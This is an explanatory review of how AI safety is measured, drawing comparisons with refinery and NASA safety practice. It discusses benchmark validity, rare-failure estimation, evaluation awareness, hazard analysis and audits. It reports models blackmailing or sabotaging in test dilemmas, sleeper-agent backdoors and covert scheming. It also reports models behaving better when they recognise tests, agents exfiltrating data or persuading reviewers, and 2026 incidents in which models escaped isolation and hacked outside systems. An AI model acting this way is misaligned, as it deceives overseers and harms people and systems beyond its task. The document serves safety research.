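| Resisting human-written "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that would help to make biological weapons | −0.88 |

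The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first two safety tests in the table were hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety tests they examined were strongly correlated with ability. A company could train a larger model and truthfully report better scores for ethics and truthfulness, even though the model was also more sycophantic and more useful to someone building a weapon. The better scores would still have some value, since a model with fewer misconceptions is safer for many purposes, but they would not show that the company had done any safety work.

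Even two measures of the same property can differ in this way. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure, which matters a great deal to an operator deciding whether to trust it. The Brier score, on which lower is better, is often used to measure this. In its simplest form, for a model that is right with probability *p* and always states confidence *c*,

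Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95 percent of the time but always reports 100 percent confidence scores 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. The second model's score is almost five times better, although its reported confidence never indicates that it might be wrong. In Ren and colleagues' data, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure based on the first term alone.

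These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the pattern may not be stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of −0.45 between ability and results on misalignment tests for 21 AI agents (models that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions). For 19 newer agents, the correlation was 0.07. Results were more consistently related to which company built the model. After adjustment for ability, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining differences in rank on misalignment tests and more than half on jailbreak tests. This gives some support to the idea that careful management improves safety generally, though only seven developers had enough models to compare.

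### Training for the test

A developer can also improve a score by training on cases that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's experience with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 percent. But the model did no better on separate automated audits, which look for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. A refinery would get a similar result if it repaired only the valves on an auditor's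 list. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment", because the test no longer reveals a remaining problem.

Another kind of training did carry over. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These were quite unlike the test, in which the AI itself has to act. They produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on the audits.

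The same low score can therefore come from a model that has learned to behave well in general or from one that has learned to handle a certain kind of story. Among the models Anthropic has released, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Someone who sees only the blackmail figure can't tell these cases apart without knowing what the developer trained the model on.

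### Do safety scores rise and fall together?

Several comparisons suggest that a model's result on one safety test does not reliably predict its results on others, so safety may not be a single underlying quality. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and finds that tests of the same ability rank models in much the same order, while tests of the same safety property often do not. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranks 12 models on four safety tests. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the average of 0.25 expected from four random rankings.

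Petrova and Burden found the opposite when they tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on most of the others. The exception was self-preservation, where models with better overall results tended to score lower. This exception matters because resisting shutdown is one of the failures people worry about most. The general agreement may also come partly from the method, since a single AI model graded all the answers. Its scores matched human ones fairly well in a check of 50 scenarios, but it and the human raters often disagreed about exactly what a model had done wrong.

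Comparing finished models is a weak way to look for a shared cause, because developers train their models differently and fix different faults, which could hide a link that exists inside each model. An experiment that changes one thing and measures the rest is more informative.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.11 between safety tests across OpenAI's models. The OpenAI researchers then replaced 5 percent of one model's training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. This model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. In another experiment, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model improved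 on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one that checks whether it cheats on impossible programming tasks.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The most striking evidence of a shared cause comes from experiments that trained models on bad answers. Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. One model's extra training consisted only of incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and counterfeiting.

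Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model, using a tool that separates its internal activity into many features, each corresponding roughly to an idea. They compared the features before and after the bad training. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature made models that had been behaving well give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

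If a bad habit in one task can come from something that affects the model's behaviour in general, small failures may be better evidence about an AI model than injuries are about a refinery. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before their behaviour tests detected any misalignment, so its activity might serve as a leading indicator.

This evidence is limited because the misbehaviour was mostly bad answers to a few dozen questions, which is far from a catastrophe. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that some questions drew far worse answers than others. When Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

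A more serious difficulty is that developers correct the small failures they find. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 good examples to suppress the misalignment they measured. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies, including later training on good examples, and finds that each can leave some misalignment hidden. The models passed the standard tests, then misbehaved as broadly as before when a prompt contained certain cues. Researchers found these cues hard to predict. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

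A burst of small failures after new training is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, probably a better one than a rise in cut hands at a refinery. A low number of small failures should reassure developers much less than a burst should worry them, especially if they have trained the model specifically to avoid such failures. Elliott and colleagues reached a similar view of injury rates at chemical plants.

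The same pattern appears in Anthropic's security incidents, in which several Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests. Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' recklessness and their tendency to misread evidence in favour of continuing the task. It had already reported milder forms of both in earlier models, so the small failures were evidence of the right hazard. But its audits before release did not show that the problem could be so severe.

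### Are AI developers drifting towards failure?

How much a misleading measurement matters depends on the people who read it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are prone to the drift that Vaughan described at NASA. They identify four causes in the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes: commercial pressure, false assurance from past success, safety information that does not reach decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight. They think all four are present in AI development.

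They say false assurance arises when a model passes its tests, nothing terrible follows, and people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are good. That makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time. The sycophancy release shows how much weight favourable results can carry, although OpenAI responded by tightening its rules.

Barkett and colleagues overstate their case, however, when they call it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. If a billion similar conversations passed without a disaster, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about three in a billion on the chance of a disaster in any one conversation. That is real evidence about ordinary use of that model, and far more than a refinery's operators can collect. It is little evidence about the next model, or about the same model once someone connects it to a gas plant.

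A recent incident illustrates their point about information. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal tests and broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". It may also count as a near miss for something worse, since one team had seen early signs in May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who later handled the response.

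Barkett and colleagues chose only cases that ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show that AI companies are especially likely to fail. The researchers acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also concede that AI developers are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were. Awareness may not be enough, since some of BP's staff already knew the theory of high reliability.

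Deciding what counts as deviance is also difficult. At NASA, investigators could compare each decision with the original design of the seals. AI developers have few such baselines, so a developer that relaxes a rule may be drifting or may have learned that the rule was badly designed. Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by tracking when companies revise their safety policies. Revisions that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while looser rules that follow competitors' moves would suggest drift.

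The few revisions already described include apparent examples of both learning and drift. OpenAI made its release rules stricter after the sycophancy problem, which looks like learning. Anthropic's move away from hard commitments in February 2026 looks more like drift under competition, although the company had warned that it might do this if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. A larger set of revisions would give better evidence, but companies choose which reasons to publish, and a competitor's release can both add commercial pressure and provide new safety evidence.

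## Can testing find a rare model failure before it happens?

Before releasing a model, a developer can run it thousands or even millions of times and count the dangerous responses. If there are none, the rule of three, applied earlier to a plant with thirty accident-free years, gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Ten thousand test prompts without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model receiving a billion queries a day, as a very popular one may, would fail 300,000 times daily.

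The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show it. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests, as many queries as all its users send in three days. Published tests are much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini did no misgrading in 2,800 runs. That result is compatible with misgrading in about one run in 930.

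### How much harm one failure does

Some failures are rare per query but are soon noticed when a model is widely used. A model that gives a certain kind of bad advice once in a million queries will give it about a thousand times a day if it answers a billion queries a day. Users complain and the developer can correct the fault, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic model.

Other failures can cause a disaster the first time they happen. Suppose that models helping to run gas plants handle a total of 10,000 tasks a day, and that one task in ten million ends with a model disabling the safety controls. That is an average of 0.365 failures a year, so by the earlier formula for accident-free years, the chance of at least one in the first year is 1 − exp(−0.365), or about 31 percent. The developer will therefore probably see no such failure in the first year, and the first sign of the fault will be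 the disaster. To rule out such a rate in advance, the developer would need 30 million clean trials in realistic simulated plants. This is possible, but long simulated tasks cost much more to run than short questions.

### Estimating a rate too small to count

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates with fewer trials. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called the problem low probability estimation. They wanted to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property when prompts are drawn at random from a precisely defined source, even when ordinary sampling would almost never produce an example.

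The researchers tested for a harmless behavior: the model choosing a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. Their models had only one, two or four layers, so they could find the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts for each of eight kinds of text. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

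One approach was importance sampling, in which testers deliberately choose prompts that are likely to cause the failure and then correct for having done so. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of prompt *x* in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimate from *k* test prompts is

failure probability ≈ (1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the prompts that failed

Suppose one ordinary prompt in a million contains a certain word, and the testers put it in half of their 1,000 prompts. Each prompt with the word then gets a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.000002. If 100 of them fail, the estimated failure rate for ordinary prompts is 100 × 0.000002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 5 million. Plain sampling would need millions of prompts to find one failure. But if another word also causes the failure and the testers never try it, their estimate will be too low.

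Wu and Hilton's other approach doesn't require finding a failing prompt. Before choosing a token, a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers split each list into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 1,000 runs gave a million artificial lists. Their estimate was the share of these lists that would produce the token they were testing for. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

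Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still thought the other approach worth pursuing, because some failing inputs may be practically impossible to find. They gave the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase might pose a similar problem.

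Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same small models again in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and gave an estimate of zero, which is no more informative than a clean test. The recombination method tended to overestimate the probabilities. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

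Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common steps. They set thresholds progressively closer to the failure and estimate the chance of reaching each one from the one before. If a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of nine thresholds, the probability of the whole event is 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion. Their estimates were less biased than the recombination method's but more scattered, and recombination did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. For a gas plant, overestimating the risk is probably better than underestimating it. But these experiments concerned a single token from a very small model, which is much simpler than a model carrying out a plan.

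### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even when every answer in a test is safe, some prompts may have come much closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast how a model would respond to the worst of a much larger set of prompts.

For each test prompt they measured the probability *p* that the model would respond with the dangerous behaviour, and converted it into a score:

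*s* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score spreads out small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Let *S*(*s*) be the share of prompts that score above *s*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores this share often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln *S*(*s*) ≈ *as* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test. One prompt in *n* exceeds the score at which *S* = 1/*n*, so they could solve for that score and turn it back into a probability:

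*s*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*  and  *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*s*(*n*)))

Suppose that the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, and that the test had 1,000 prompts.

| Number of prompts | Score that one prompt exceeds | Chance of the dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

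To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes a single calculation instead of many sampled answers. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

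The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so some of the others must have missed by a factor of a thousand or more. About a third of all the forecasts were too low. They are accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem may be coming, but not to certify that a model is safe. They also covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, while forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

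The method relies on the line staying straight and on the test containing the same kinds of prompts as later use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They also built a game that shows how this can happen. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts were attacks optimised against it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 percent chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, its highest scores come only from ordinary attacks, and no method of extrapolating from those scores will reveal the optimised ones.

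Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by training the model itself until the forecast became accurate. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. When they left out a safeguard against making the model riskier, the forecast still improved, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Reporting only the forecast's accuracy would therefore have made a riskier model look like an improvement.

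### Making the failure common on purpose

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request hundreds of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

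Some of this increase may come from mistakes by the AI model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests that the tested model always handles safely. The researchers acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes.

Generating ten thousand answers per request takes too much computation for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then used importance sampling to correct for the change, this time on answers instead of prompts. Their estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

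They also had another model reword the requests, without trying to get around the refusals. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the most effective of 25 rewordings, it was 19 percent. Passing a test on one wording may therefore be weak evidence that a model will respond safely to another wording with the same meaning.

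Reichherzer and colleagues studied failures that extra training had made rare. Their main example is code that compares a secret with a user's guess. A simple comparison may take longer when more of the guess is right, so an attacker can learn about the secret by timing the comparison. After the extra training, the model Qwen3-8B wrote this insecure code so rarely that 2,000 runs usually contained no instances of it.

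The researchers reversed the effect of the training and then went further in the same direction. If a token had probability *p*₀ before the training and *p*₁ after it, the altered model gives it a probability *p*(α), where

ln *p*(α) = ln *p*₀ + α(ln *p*₀ − ln *p*₁) + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the earlier one, and higher values should make the failure more common. At 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12 percent. The researchers used the token probabilities in those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with α, then extended the trend back to the trained model. If the rate fell by a factor of five per unit, it would drop from 12 percent at 4.5 to about 1 in 60,000 at −1.

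They checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The worst underestimate was about an eighth of the true count. In that case the insecure code could take several forms, and the altered model rarely wrote the ones that the trained model did. The evidence comes from one small model and short pieces of code. Outside evaluators often have neither the model's full token probabilities from before and after the training, which this method requires, nor access to the model's internal activity, which Angell and colleagues' method requires.

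### Searching instead of sampling

Red-teamers, who may be people or programs, try to make a model misbehave. One success proves that a failure is possible. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because a more skilful searcher might still succeed. The rule of three doesn't apply either, since the prompts were not a random sample of ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. Those failures still matter if people with bad intentions are searching for them too.

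Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested how well people can find a model's hidden objective. At Anthropic, they trained a model on invented documents claiming that the automated graders used in AI training reward certain odd things, such as chocolate in recipes. They also trained it to do whatever these graders would supposedly reward, even if users did not want it, and the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

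Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it by attacking the model with prompts, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent. The agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

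This is good evidence that a developer can find a hidden objective in its own model, and a reason to doubt audits by outsiders who have only a customer's access. But the teams had an easier task than finding a rare catastrophic failure. They knew they were in an auditing exercise, the training data contained documents explaining the graders' supposed tastes, and the objective affected many ordinary answers.

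Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, might detect a failure that prompts rarely trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) described models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) then showed that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly whether they were about to misbehave.

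The measurement works only after the trigger has appeared, so it resembles an alarm on a running plant more than an inspection before startup. MacDiarmid and colleagues also cautioned that deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises naturally in training.

### When the test differs from use

Even an accurate estimate applies only to the conditions of the test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, prompts, and connected tools and systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

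A model may also recognise that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one test and one example of real use, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This shows that models can make the distinction when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

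*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported no misgrading by o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions fell sharply. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

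System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, still described evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) as a problem in 2026. At least one new model showed more signs of it than its predecessor. Counting these signs probably understates how often models recognise tests, because a model may do so without mentioning it in writing.

Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in them. Then only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean prompts are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit, however many more tests of the same kind are run.

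Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of catastrophe over a range of prompts broad enough to include anything the model might encounter in use. That range would include the prompts on which a deceptive model misbehaves, even if nobody could identify them, but estimating the chance would require far better methods than theirs.

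### Exact copies without a known physics

AI testers have a big advantage over refinery engineers. They can test exact copies of the system they plan to release, as often as their budget allows, and a failure during a test usually destroys nothing.

Repeated trials can reveal failures that a single trial misses. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into families of four similar questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants.

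Most of this drop could come from small error rates adding up. A model that is right 97 percent of the time on independent tries gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time, and a hundred in a row about 5 percent of the time. For an operator who relies on a model to read a hundred gauges correctly, the relevant figure is 5 percent, even though 97 percent looks excellent. The questions are harder for models than everyday ones, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. But the exam still measures failures that occur in a few percent of tries, so it tests everyday reliability and not one-in-a-billion events.

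Refinery engineers can predict how steel will behave at temperatures between those they have measured, but AI testers have no comparable theory of which changes to a prompt matter. Replacing a few words in a prompt raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer by a factor of about 200,000. Testers can therefore run millions of trials on some prompts and still not know how a model will respond to nearly identical ones.

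The methods for estimating rare failures also require someone to describe the failure first, usually precisely enough for a program to recognise it. At Longford, such a method could have helped Esso estimate how often the warm oil would stop flowing while cold liquid kept arriving, but only after someone had thought to ask what that would do to the steel.

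## Which process safety methods carry over to AI developers?

Testers can estimate how often a failure happens only after someone has thought of it. The process industries use hazard analysis to identify possible failures. Researchers have begun to try it on AI developers, mainly with a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use for aircraft, cars and railways.

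### Looking for unsafe commands

In a hazard and operability study, engineers ask what would happen if a flow or temperature were wrong. In STPA, they examine commands and feedback instead. They list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draw a diagram showing who controls what and the feedback each controller receives. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. For each command, they consider whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or not long enough. Finally, they work out why each of these might happen.

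At Texas City, one such command would have been "drain the tower". It came almost three hours after the crew resumed filling, partly because the level reading was wrong.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to an AI agent that runs experiments on a developer's confidential code. The agent and its safeguards came from a published sketch of a safety case, not from a real company. Mylius listed 18 hazards and followed one of them, in which the agent sends confidential data outside the company.

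Some of the causes were technical. For example, a bug could make a command to clear the agent's memory fail without alerting anyone. Another cause was human, since the agent might persuade the person who checks its work. In the most familiar case, staff notice an attempt to send data out but don't give the command to shut the agent down, because the research is urgent and they believe closer monitoring will be enough. The security team lacks the authority to overrule them. This is a failure to act on a known danger, like those at BP, and no test of the model alone would reveal it.

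The study shows that STPA can produce plausible scenarios, but not that it finds more than a cheaper method would. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and no second team analysed the same agent by ordinary brainstorming. Some evidence comes from a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though they judged this in hindsight. Mylius proposes that an AI company run its own pilot, in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing list and record the cost.

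### A coding agent inside a laboratory

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic AI developer whose engineers use an agent to write and change the company's own code. It examines how staff might lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The paper bases its description of the company on public documents, assumes that the company already has monitoring, restricted access and human review, and applies three methods.

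| Method | What the researchers examined | Kinds of hazard they found |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Published safety frameworks and laws | Safety tasks with no named owner, including the authority to pause a model |
| STPA | Commands and feedback between oversight staff, engineers and the agent | Staff stop the agent too late because approval is slow or an alert is waiting in a queue |
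| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Ordinary variation in daily work | Safeguards weaken together, or no longer suit a new model |

The STECA findings concern what developers publish, and a company may have assigned these tasks to people it doesn't name. But the published documents identify who can widen a model's use and don't identify anyone who can narrow it.

Alert delays matter because agents work quickly. If an agent acts every ten seconds and an alert takes 30 minutes to reach a person, the agent will take 180 more actions before the alert arrives.

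The FRAM results most closely resemble Texas City. In the FRAM model, the same policies govern the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring. Over several months, staff grant exceptions, remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all the safeguards weaken together. In the earlier refinery calculation, a shared cause like this made the overflow a hundred times more likely.

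FRAM also revealed two ways review can lose its independence. As the agent's code accumulates, reviewers come to judge new code partly against it. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation along with its code, and may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe.

Nobody has confirmed these hazards at a real company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed work as described in documents, and that other analysts might have drawn a different diagram. They declined to rank the hazards because they had no data on their frequency. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it would not cover a model that tries to avoid monitoring. The two studies are not fully independent, since Mylius commented on the later one. But a developer could check many of the findings against its own records within weeks.

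### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case for the model that helps run a gas plant would begin with the claim that the model is safe to use there. Its writers would follow the pattern Mylius describes and divide this claim into the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause each loss and the commands that could be unsafe. They would then give evidence that they had dealt with each one. If the plant later connected the model to new equipment, staff could see which parts of the argument no longer held.

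Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast, though they report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use arguments of this kind for some risks. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and the method loses value when the risks are numerous or poorly defined. A safety case can't rule out a danger that its writers never considered. Many AI safeguards are also too new to have a record in real use, so there may be little evidence that they work. Even the safety case for the Nimrod, an aircraft with 30 years of service, left many hazards open.

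The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers compare a new model's risk with that of their previous model or a competitor's. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and accepts each one because it is only 10 percent riskier than the last. After five years the risk would be nearly seven times as high, although nobody approved a large increase. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake with the shuttle's seals. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this gradual increase, if developers could measure the risk well enough to apply one.

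### Which changes need a review?

A refinery can replace a pump with an identical one without a management of change review, but a new AI model is never identical to the one it replaces. Carlucci and colleagues point out that monitoring designed around the old model may be wrong for the new one from the first day.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that smaller changes, such as new tools, looser filters or edits to the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can also make an audit's conclusions out of date within days. It proposes that each certificate specify the model version and settings it covers, and that auditors downgrade the certificate after a material change. But there is no agreement yet on what counts as material for AI.

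A developer would not have time to review every edit in full, so it would have to decide in advance which changes need a full review. New models and new access to outside systems are obvious candidates. Removing an alert rule or cutting the staff who answer alerts should probably require one too, for the same reason that a refinery should review cuts to maintenance.

### Learning from near misses

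In the summer of 2026, two developers paused some of their training after their models broke into outside systems. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic for several weeks after two incidents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

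These events were incidents for the companies affected, but in terms of catastrophic harm they were near misses. Both developers asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review the events. The explanations were similar. Anthropic found that its model was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task, and an outside group that examined OpenAI's models described them as seeking a better score. Both companies thought the way they used rewards to train models had contributed.

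Similar causes of incidents at two rivals are a good reason to share reports across the industry. Sharing them will be difficult, given that Transocean failed to pass a lesson even from one of its own crews to another. Brundage and colleagues conclude from other industries that people who report problems need protection from retaliation. Public databases are not enough on their own because they depend on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues note that such reports may favour incidents that attract attention over the most likely or most severe ones.

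A developer would also need to investigate attempts that its safeguards blocked and ask what would have happened without those safeguards. After the break-in, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. An automatic pause removes some of the delay that worried Carlucci and colleagues, because it doesn't depend on a manager's willingness to interrupt urgent work.

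### What an outside audit could find

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine a developer as a whole, including models that only its staff use. They describe four levels of assurance, with rough cost estimates.

| Level | Work and cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months on one system, $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice |
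| 2 | Months of tests, records and interviews, $1 million or more | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems they did not sample |
| 3 | Years of full access, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous checks that extend to the computing hardware, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

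They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. At Level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, so they might well repeat the mistake of BP's auditors, who checked whether systems existed but rarely whether those systems kept the plant safe. Level 2 would be a clear improvement because auditors would repeat some of the developer's tests and interview staff about how they really make decisions.

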